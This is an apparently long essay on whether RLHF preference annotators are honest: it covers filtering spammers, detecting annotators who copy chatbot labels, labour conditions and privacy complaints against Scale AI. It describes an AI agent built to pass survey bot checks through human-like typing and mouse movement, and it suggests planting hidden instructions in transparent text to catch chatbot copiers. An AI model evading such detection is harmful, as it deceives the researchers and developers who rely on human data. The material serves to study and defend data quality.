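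The methods did well against artificial spammers who answered at random, but most real spammers were indistinguishable from honest people. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest annotators. Fleisig and colleagues caution that the original researchers used several kinds of checks to identify the spammers and may have been wrong about some of them.

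Developers sometimes remove far more than 4 per cent. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) dropped annotators who failed test questions, gave the same answer on more than 80 per cent of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60 per cent, which cut the annotations from 1,149,144 to 480,412. It also discarded questionnaires with low agreement, after which average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. That rise is weak evidence of quality because removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were careless, a problem that *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises in annotation generally.

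Forcing annotators to choose one winner can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79 per cent of 107 prompts, at least two responses each had the support of two out of three participants. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and random ticking at that rate would produce the same result on about 80 per cent of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

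How disagreement between raters is handled affects the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training on every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority rating and 0.039 for only unanimous ratings. The unanimous set was much smaller, because raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of responses. Size probably doesn't explain the weaker result for majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per response and lowered the score by 0.229.

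Who rated the training data also mattered, though less. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. A filter that removed only some of the women would presumably have a smaller effect than replacing them all with men.

### The cost of keeping everyone

A developer who removes nobody also keeps the saboteurs and the people who always choose the longer answer, and a small group with a shared habit can reverse close comparisons. Even honest labels can cause problems when they conflict. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Stating what each preference was about helped to avoid this.

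*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The most successful method dropped each label that a majority of six public reward models disagreed with. It raised the average score of the trained model's answers on all four datasets, for instance from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's. Reversing those labels instead lowered the score on three of the four, and several other methods also did harm.

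These results support cleaning, but they provide little evidence about its effect on dissenters. Yeh and Li used another reward model and GPT-4o to judge the answers. If the reward models all score long answers higher, they will reject the labels of people who prefer short ones, and a judge may rate the result as an improvement.

### Alternatives to exclusion

The table again uses the 1,000 annotators and assumes that they all supply the same number of labels. The second check has the same error rates as the first. The human review clears 80 per cent of the honest people flagged and 20 per cent of the dishonest ones.

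| What the vendor does | Labels from dishonest annotators | Honest labels from people who prefer short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Excludes everyone flagged | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| Gives flagged people half weight | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| Excludes people only if a second, independent check also flags them | 1.0% | 19.2% |
| Excludes people only after a human review | 1.5% | 18.4% |

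Giving suspect annotators half weight leaves more dishonest labels in the data than removing them, and still under-represents the minority. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that down-weights more selectively. The model estimates a separate answer for each group of annotators and gives less weight to people who often depart from their own group's answer. In simulations with a 20 per cent minority, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

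The simulated items had five labels each, so on average only one came from the minority, and one person's error could be mistaken for the group's opinion. The model also requires each annotator's group as input. If annotators report this themselves, impostors who claim to belong to a small group could distort that group's answers.

A second check looks best in the table only because its errors are independent of the first check's. Repeating an agreement check would flag many of the same people, because someone who prefers short answers will disagree with the majority again. A self-consistency check would clear people with a steady preference, but it would also clear anyone who always picks the longer answer.

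Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, 5 per cent repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats can expose an annotator who answers at random, but they are too few to reliably detect one who answers 80 per cent of items carefully. If nearly everyone answers a repeated pair inconsistently, the developer can drop that pair instead of removing the annotators.

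Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend a review before excluding anyone, which seems sensible given that Scale had a list of people it had banned by mistake. Asking annotators to explain their labels may not help much, since when Wu's participants were asked to justify choices they had never made, they usually accepted them as their own. A reviewer could learn more by checking a professional licence or asking the annotator new gold questions. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing all 140 people would take 35 hours.

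## Can annotators' use of language models be detected?

Checking a professional licence would not catch a real nurse who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and submits its choice as their own judgment. This was not a problem in the early studies of Mechanical Turk, because few programs could do such work well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Most of the evidence on how often annotators use chatbots comes from writing tasks.

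### How many crowd workers used language models?

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Ready-made detectors worked poorly. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study. It classified about 99 per cent of test examples correctly.

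The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) a greater than even probability of coming from a model, and gave 15 of them (33 per cent) a probability of at least 98 per cent. Keystroke records supported its results, since it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20 to 61 per cent.

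A month later, a larger team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), and again estimated that about a third had used a model. In a second experiment with 720 people, the team asked some participants not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy. The estimate fell from 28 to 16 per cent. Asking people whether they had used a model helped little. Of 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using one.

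Estimates from 2025 differ widely between sites. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants, about 9 per cent of whom submitted text they could not have typed. That summer, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Some of the admissions on Mechanical Turk may have been random clicks, but 39 of the 41 people flagged there would have been flagged for copying and pasting alone.

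The tasks and the detection methods both changed, so the drop on Prolific from a third to under a tenth doesn't show that people became more honest. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and a chatbot does it well, whereas a short opinion about drones takes little effort to write.

### Survey respondents that run by themselves

A worker can also have a program complete an entire survey. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. One part of the program reads each page, transcribes any audio and describes any images. A language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in most tests) picks an answer that fits an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and its own earlier answers. The first part waits for a plausible reading time, then enters the answer with human-like mouse movements and typing mistakes.

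The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a model but very hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

Westwood did not measure how many real respondents are programs. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that passing isolated checks is far easier than keeping an account on a site that tracks people's identities, devices and behaviour across many studies. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the program's code, which prevents others from reproducing the results. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

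Two studies from 2026 looked for such programs on real sites. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five tests that many agents but few people failed. These measured typing patterns, hid instructions in transparent text, set a task that is easier for models than for people, and used Google's reCAPTCHA. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4 per cent of the people and by every agent working on its own, including those that ran on an improved version of Westwood's instructions, except for one agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent passed the four tests it faced, but it cost $6.23 to run per survey, and the survey paid $1.

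On the survey sites, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, gives lower figures of 11 to 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk and 1 per cent or less elsewhere. Prolific funded that study and supplied its detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by people, but that Westwood objected that outsiders can't check this result because Prolific has not released the detector.

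Part of the gap probably comes from people who paste their answers. The typing test alone flagged 37 per cent of the Mechanical Turk sample, and it can flag both programs and people who copy answers from a chatbot. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may still miss people who consult a model and enter the answers themselves, as an annotator who copies preference labels from a model would.

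### The dismissals on OpenAI projects

In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor said that people lose their jobs over it "all the time", and that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI, saying they had "needed a little boost", and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

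An internal document tells contractors who review other people's work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. Reviewers may not use other AI tools either, including translation tools and Grammarly. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and the document advises them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. As a result, a wrongly accused contractor cannot respond to the specific evidence.

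Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It did not say how it confirms this. "Tons" is too vague to give a rate, and the dismissals include only people reviewers caught or thought they had caught.

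There are good reasons for the ban on detectors, which do much worse when a model edits or imitates a person's writing than when it writes from scratch. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020, whose answers must be human, and had models produce matching ones. They measured how often a detector rated a random AI response as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on text that a model had written from scratch. When a model only polished a person's own answer, the best scores were 0.64 to 0.74. When a model imitated one respondent across a whole survey, the best scores averaged 0.61.

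A new method did better on the imitations, raising the average to 0.75, by analysing all of a respondent's answers together. People vary the length of their answers more than models do, and they skip more optional questions. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of people, the method caught 28 per cent of the imitations. At those rates, if 90 of a vendor's 1,000 contractors used AI, it would flag about 25 of them and about 46 honest people.

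### Why a click is harder to check than an essay

Language model use is harder to detect in a preference label than in a written summary, because the label records only a choice between A and B. A 100-word summary contains many choices of vocabulary, punctuation and order, and someone has to type or paste it. To label a preference, an annotator can give both answers to a chatbot, read its verdict and click. This leaves no style to examine, and the annotator pastes nothing into the form, so the copy-and-paste test that caught most of the Mechanical Turk workers in the drone survey would miss this person, and disabling paste would not help.

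A copied label would also pass most of the checks that catch careless annotators:

- Westwood's program shows that models rarely fail attention checks.
- A chatbot would usually get gold questions right, because their answers are clear.
- A model that repeats its choices as reliably as a careful person would pass a self-consistency check just as often.

Comparing annotators' labels with an expert's may not reveal who copied from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's preference labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. An annotator who copied GPT-4's labels could therefore have looked better than an honest one.

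Still, an annotator who only wants to save time has less reason to use a model to choose an option than to write an essay, because guessing is quicker. The drone survey offers some evidence of this. Suspected AI users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for everyone else, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Many of these people had probably used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Better checks on guessing could therefore encourage annotators to copy a chatbot's answers, which would pass.

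### Timing, behaviour on the page and written reasons

Researchers often treat unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a clue. But in the drone survey the suspected AI users were slower, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6 for the others, though a gap that large could be due to chance.

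Response times can mislead. An annotator who copies from a language model can wait before clicking, and *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* withdraws an earlier suggestion that response-time patterns had revealed bots in a Prolific dataset. Someone who labels two long answers in five seconds has not read them, but the developer can't tell whether they guessed or asked a model.

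Besides timing, a developer can log when an annotator copies the answers or switches to another tab, but people do both for innocent reasons, such as looking up a fact. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper limit on AI use through copying and pasting on that page, although one answer did include the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". When Xu and Malkin treated frequent tab switching as a sign of AI use, they wrongly flagged many people and missed many others. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same for people who used AI and people who didn't.

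Hidden instructions might work better for preference labels. A developer could put an instruction in transparent text between the two answers, telling a model to choose the obviously worse one. An annotator who copied the whole page into a chatbot would copy the instruction too. If they submitted the chatbot's choice on several such pairs, innocent mistakes would be an unlikely explanation. The trap fails if the annotator photographs the screen, because the text is invisible, or if the chatbot ignores the instruction. A screen reader might also read the instruction aloud to a blind annotator.

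Asking annotators for a written reason gives the developer text to examine. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, asking people to justify their answers was the best practice for catching bots until language models could write the justifications. Keystroke records can still show whether someone typed or pasted a reason, so asking for one makes it harder to copy everything from a chatbot. But an annotator can copy a chatbot's choice and type their own reason, and Wu's experiment suggests that people can easily justify a choice they didn't make.

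### Comparing annotators with a model

If many annotators copy the same model, ordinary peer prediction rewards them for agreeing with one another. Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted a version that takes how often two annotators agree on the same pair and subtracts how often their choices match on two different pairs. This removes agreement that comes from both of them choosing A most of the time. In the adapted version, a model also labels the pairs, and the two different pairs are drawn only from those where the model made the same choice.

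Suppose careful people always agree with one another but agree with the model on only 70 per cent of pairs, and the model chooses A on half of all pairs. Among the pairs where the model chooses A, a copier always chooses A and a careful person does so 70 per cent of the time. The two therefore match 70 per cent of the time whether they see the same pair or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two careful people match on every shared pair but on only 58 per cent of different ones (0.7² + 0.3²), so they score 0.42 (1 − 0.58). The pairs where the model chooses B give the same results.

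| Annotators compared | Ordinary score | Score using the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful people | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| A copier and a careful person | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |
| A coin-flipper and anyone else | 0 | 0 |
| A copier of a different model and a careful person | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Two copiers of that different model | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last two rows assume that the other model agrees with careful people on 90 per cent of pairs and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Two people who copy this other model score higher than two careful people. A developer therefore has to guess which model the annotators are using, or repeat the test with several models.

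Zhang, Pang and colleagues tried the method on 10,461 comparisons labelled by people from Prolific. No one knew which of these people had cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20 per cent of the annotators copied GPT-4, up to 20 per cent answered at random, and up to 20 per cent nearly always gave the most common label. The method scored a randomly chosen honest annotator above a randomly chosen cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for four alternatives, including the method of Dawid and Skene. In the worst tenth of runs, the new method's figure was about 77 per cent or less, and the alternatives' was 45 per cent or less, which is worse than guessing.

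The test favoured the method in one respect, since the cheaters and the developer both used GPT-4. When the researchers used different models for the two roles, the copied labels often stayed clearly related to the human ones, as the last rows of the table show. The older methods often did better when all the cheaters answered at random or out of habit. The method also has no guarantee against someone who forms an opinion and then mixes it with the model's.

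An honest annotator whose preferences happen to match the model's would also score close to zero. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate an annotator further, perhaps with hidden instructions, but weak grounds for dismissal.

### Does copying matter if developers use AI labels anyway?

Developers openly use models to label preferences. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the labellers included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, which received up to eight worked examples and much the same guidelines as the human annotators. If developers accept these labels, it might seem harmless for an annotator to copy a label from a model.

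The harm comes from the buyer's belief that the labels are independent human judgments. If five annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If three of them instead copy the same model, which is right 75 per cent of the time, they always form the majority, so it is right only 75 per cent of the time. The combined result is less accurate even though each copied label is more likely to be right than the one it replaced. The annotators also agree more often, which the buyer may take as a sign of quality. A buyer who knew that the three labels came from one model could count them as a single vote.

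Copied labels can also make a model look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) graded GPT-4 against two sets of labels, one from people working alone and one from people who had seen its suggestions. On a scale where 1 means the model found every correct label and added no wrong ones, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those made with its help. The annotators who saw suggestions weren't cheating, and they could reject what GPT-4 suggested. Someone who copied every answer would presumably inflate the score further.

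We know less about how copied and human preference labels differ in content. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that human labellers had something in common that none of the five models they tested reproduced, but those models are now old. In the drone survey, suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions differently from everyone else. For example, they said they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether those answers came from a model or from careless clicking.

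On some questions, a model may be closer to expert opinion than the annotators are. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, a 2025 study, reports that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and that their ratings were also high compared with the models'. Copying a model might have brought the workers' labels closer to the experts', but a developer who wanted to know how ordinary users would react to a reply would still have lost that information.

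## Which labour-market differences break the comparison?

Most checks for carelessness and chatbot use need a long record of one person's work. Requesters on Mechanical Turk seldom had one, because a typical survey lasted minutes and the next might draw different workers. RLHF annotators often stay for months, so they leave more evidence and have more to lose.

### Months of work instead of minutes

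*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. The median respondent had been with their employer for a year and was paid for 29 hours a week. At 1,000 labels a week, the illustrative rate used earlier, a year's work comes to about 50,000 labels. A vendor that repeated 5 per cent of the comparisons would have 110 repeated pairs in a little over two weeks, enough in the earlier example to tell a somewhat careless annotator from a fully careful one. A ten-minute survey is too short for that many repeats.

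The extra data is much less use against careful impostors, whose labels on general questions will look as honest after 50,000 as after 50.

A lasting job also gives people a reason to behave. Suppose the job is worth w dollars a week more to an annotator than their next-best option, and cutting corners saves them time worth g dollars a week. Each week an honest annotator has a probability s of losing the job for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and cutting corners adds c to that probability. Over the whole job, an honest annotator gains w/s on average and a dishonest one gains (w + g)/(s + c). Honesty therefore pays better when

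c > sg/w

With w at $100 and g at $50, c has to be more than half of s to deter cheating. If the work lasts about a year on average (s = 2 per cent), the vendor has to catch more than 1 per cent of cheats a week. If it lasts about five weeks (s = 20 per cent), the vendor has to catch more than 10 per cent a week. The same check may therefore work on a steady project and fail on a short one, although this calculation assumes that annotators care only about money and value later pay as much as today's.

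Mechanical Turk workers could damage their approval ratings by lying, but requesters rarely discovered a false claim about a kayak, so the risk was small. An annotator who can open a new account after a ban, as some of Scale's contractors reportedly did, also has less to lose than the formula suggests.

### A trait, a credential or a country

An impostor on Mechanical Turk had to claim a trait only once, and often nobody could check it, whereas a dishonest annotator may have to keep up a false profession or country throughout a project. That should deter some people, and it gives the vendor more chances to catch the rest. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* describes checks on users' identities and skills at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter".

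The credential doesn't always matter to the work, though. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had wanted experts in certain areas of biology, but people without advanced degrees ended up doing the same tasks. A false degree would be almost impossible to spot on such a project and would do little harm to the labels.

The opposite problem arises when vendors give honest people work outside their field. In the survey, 46 per cent of respondents said they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for at least several times a week. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked "critical expertise". According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who follows that instruction may produce the same labels as an impostor without lying to anyone. In a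 Mechanical Turk study for women, by contrast, a man usually had to make a false claim to take part.

### Does higher pay lead to more lying?

The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment on ordinary Americans, not Mechanical Turk workers. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) invited members of a nationally representative panel to a one-minute survey about vaccines, and 2,275 people responded. The invitation stated the payment but not the eligibility requirement, which people learned only when they opened the survey.

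Some groups qualified only if they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they hadn't. Each group was offered $5, $10 or $20. In a control group, where the answer didn't affect payment, 52.2 per cent reported a recent vaccine. In the group that was offered $5 and had to have had the vaccine to qualify, 63.1 per cent reported one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra 10.9 points came from the 47.8 per cent who hadn't had one, so about 22.8 per cent of ineligible people lied.

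| Payment | Ineligible people who falsely claimed a vaccine | Ineligible people who falsely denied one | Gap in reported vaccination between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 22.8% | 10.9% | 16.6 points |
| $10 | 22.2% | 19.9% | 21.0 points |
| $20 | 20.7% | 10.5% | 15.4 points |

People seem more willing to claim a vaccine than to deny one, but error in the control group's figure may explain much of the difference. If the true figure were 55 per cent, which is well within the margin of error, the estimates at $5 would be 18 and 15 per cent. The last column avoids this problem because, if ineligible people lie at the same rate in both directions, the gap between the two groups equals that rate, whatever share of people had the vaccine.

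Those rates, 15 to 21 per cent, are close to one value of d from Mechanical Turk, the 0.16 estimated from Hydock's survey for women. People evidently lie to qualify for paid work outside Mechanical Turk too, which makes it more plausible that annotators would do so.

Fernandez Lynch and colleagues found no sign that larger payments led to more lying, but their samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Based on the differences in the table, raising the payment from $5 to $20 could have changed the rate of lying by anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 9. All three amounts were also generous for a minute's work, so any effect of pay may already have levelled off at $5. Fernandez Lynch acknowledged in Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* that other amounts might have given different results. A later ethics paper, *The ethical permissibility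 of financial incentives*, also treats it as uncertain whether small payments would reduce deception.

Specialist annotation at $150 an hour pays $3,000 for a 20-hour week, 150 times the largest payment in the experiment. A comparison of $5 and $20 can't show that a sum this large has no effect.

Higher pay can also increase the share of impostors without making anyone more willing to lie. The experiment invited people at random, but people share advertisements for well-paid work. Suppose this wider audience lowers the share of cardiologists among the advertisement's readers from 1 to 0.5 per cent, while 3 per cent of the other readers still apply by falsely claiming to be cardiologists. If the vendor doesn't check applicants' claims, the impostor share rises from 75 to 86 per cent.

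The vaccine survey also hints that impostors give their own views once they are in a study. Respondents rated statements about childhood vaccines on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view. In the control group, vaccinated people averaged 3.87 and unvaccinated people 3.58. About 17 per cent of those who claimed to be vaccinated when money depended on it were lying. If the liars had given their own views, the average for everyone who made that claim would have been about 3.82, and the actual average was 3.81.

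Those who denied having a vaccine averaged 3.43, lower than either group in the control condition. About 13 per cent of them were lying. If the liars had given their own views, they would have raised the average to about 3.62. For the liars alone to account for the lower figure, they would have had to average about 2.4, exaggerating the hostility they expected of unvaccinated people much as the men in the phone-case study exaggerated women's taste for pink. But chance could also explain the figure, and Fernandez Lynch and colleagues found no significant difference in either direction.

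In a Penn Medicine news release, Largent, the senior author, recommended using objective measures instead of self-reports whenever possible. A vendor can check whether an annotator has a nursing licence more easily than a researcher can check whether a participant has had a flu vaccine.

### Why a false location pays

An annotator who lies about their location earns more for every hour they work, whereas a false claim about a vaccine pays once. The news agency AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. AFP reports that most labellers live in low-wage countries and that pay is usually much higher in America and Europe. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) describes Kenyan labellers who often earn only a few dollars a day. Median pay in the US survey was $15 an hour.

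Someone who earns $5 for an eight-hour day makes about 63 cents an hour. If they rented a US account paying $15 an hour and kept 40 per cent, the share AlgorithmWatch's reporters offered in their account-trading inquiry, they would make $6 an hour. The Penn experiment gives little reason to doubt that a tenfold difference matters, because it tested whether randomly chosen Americans would tick a false box, not whether people with few other jobs available would look for a way into a better-paid market.

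GIZ (2026), the German development agency, links the growth of outsourced data work in poorer countries to high youth unemployment and weak regulation. Poor alternatives raise w in the deterrence formula, so people who already have an account have more reason to protect it. Poor alternatives also increase the incentive to get an account by deception.

The lie is hard to detect if the account's owner cooperates, because the owner can pass the identity checks. The comparison with Mechanical Turk holds up well on this point, since workers abroad had a similar reason to appear American there.

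A vendor could remove much of the temptation to lie about location by paying the same rate everywhere, just as a two-step prescreen removes the reward for giving a particular answer. Equal pay would cost more, and it would not help on projects that exclude some countries altogether.

### Who gains from finding fraud?

Requesters on Mechanical Turk used the data they collected, so false answers spoiled their own research. An AI developer may be several contracts away from its annotators. Respondents to the US survey named 28 vendors. One of them, GlobalLogic, employed some workers directly and hired others through at least seven subcontractors.

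The reviewers in this chain may know less than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. Managers often advised workers in this position to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead of appealing.

A vendor that charges by volume must pay to investigate and replace any fraudulent work it finds. Suppose it expects $1 million in profit from a client, and finding and replacing suspect labels would cost $50,000. The spending pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of losing the client by at least five percentage points. A client that can't tell good preference labels from bad ones is unlikely to leave because of the bad ones.

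In principle, vendors have a lot to lose if a client leaves. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an article by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, reports that a single client can bring in 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024.

But clients also leave for reasons unrelated to fraud. Google said it ended the Appen contract to improve efficiency. It reportedly cut ties with Scale AI in 2025 because Meta had bought 49 per cent of the company and might learn about Google's plans. The formula for annotators also applies to vendors, so a vendor that could lose its client at any time has less reason to spend money protecting the relationship. SOMO's evidence is about vendors' dependence on their clients, though, and doesn't show that any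 vendor ignored fraud.

A developer can reduce its dependence on the vendor by adding gold questions that the vendor doesn't know about, or by having its own staff label a sample of the same pairs. Either would restore some of the direct view of the answers that a Mechanical Turk requester had by default.

### Do bad conditions cause bad labels?

There is good evidence that many data workers face conditions that could encourage careless work. In the US survey:

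- 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks.
- 14 per cent found the standards for keeping their job completely clear.
- 69 per cent had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of these people said the times were often too short to do the work accurately.
- 31 per cent had been suspended at some point, usually without pay.

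These percentages may overstate the problems in the industry. The union piloted the questionnaire with its members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The respondents also included search raters, writers and at least one Mechanical Turk worker, so the percentages are not specific to preference annotators.

Other reports describe strong pressure to work fast. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, cites the sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years. Based on interviews with workers, he said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for ten of those hours would have three minutes for each task.

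Whether annotators have enough time depends on the task. At 240 words a minute, reading two 600-word answers takes five minutes, without comparing them or checking any facts. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length task, grade it and write feedback. An honest worker with so little time may skim and choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, and that bias toward length does a lot of harm to a reward model.

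Workers may also skip the task. More than 60 per cent of the respondents with time limits said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the limits were too short. Skipping avoids a rushed label, but if people mostly skip long or difficult pairs, the dataset will contain too few of those pairs.

None of this measures the effect on labels. Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that rushing made them less accurate, and one fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of poor or unusable work. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) also argues that clients' practices undermine the quality of data work. These are informed opinions, but the survey did not compare anyone's labels with an expert's. Kay's comparison of three sites at the same pay is a reason to be cautious about blaming conditions alone.

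A vendor could settle the matter fairly cheaply by randomly giving annotators three, six or twelve minutes for the same pairs, then comparing how often each group agreed with an expert and how often it chose the longer answer. The vendor could test clearer instructions the same way.

The effect of sudden suspensions is easier to predict. If honest people expect to lose their accounts at random, s rises and honesty protects them less. Outlier, for example, suspended one worker for three months, and the worker suspected an automated error because a manager eventually had the account restored. But explaining suspensions could also help scammers. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform gave few details in order to stop scammers, and objected that it was punishing good people along with bad ones.

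### Forums and confidential projects

Traps for dishonest respondents can become widely known, as the invented drug "bindro" did. Mechanical Turk workers had forums where word of such traps could spread. A worker community can also discourage cheating, because regular workers lose income if a requester finds the data useless and stops posting tasks.

AI projects are usually more secretive. Non-disclosure agreements are common, and some workers in the US survey said the agreements made it hard to describe their jobs on a résumé. Koebler reports that the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, is campaigning against strict agreements. Secrecy should slow the spread of gold questions and their answers, but it also makes it harder for annotators to learn what others consider acceptable or to tell outsiders about a project full of spam.

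Secrecy has not completely isolated annotators from each other. Several respondents to the US survey had made friends among their co-workers, and the groups that trade Outlier accounts use ordinary messaging apps. People who want to cheat may find each other more easily than honest workers do, because they can discuss how to rent an account without revealing anything about a client's project. No study seems to have measured whether confidentiality raises or lowers the rate of cheating among annotators.

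### How closely can a vendor watch?

Academic researchers often knew very little about their participants. Vendors collect far more information, and European regulators now have to decide whether one vendor has collected too much.

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints, set out in noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), concern Outlier, where workers write prompts and rank model answers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. The regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

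noyb objects to tracking tools on workers' devices, to repeated face and identity checks by a company called Persona, and to Scale's alleged failure to answer workers who asked for their own data. The complaints mention up to 19 trackers, according to Bot Mutiny. Researchers who worked with noyb found that records of keystrokes and mouse movements could be turned into a replay of a whole work session.

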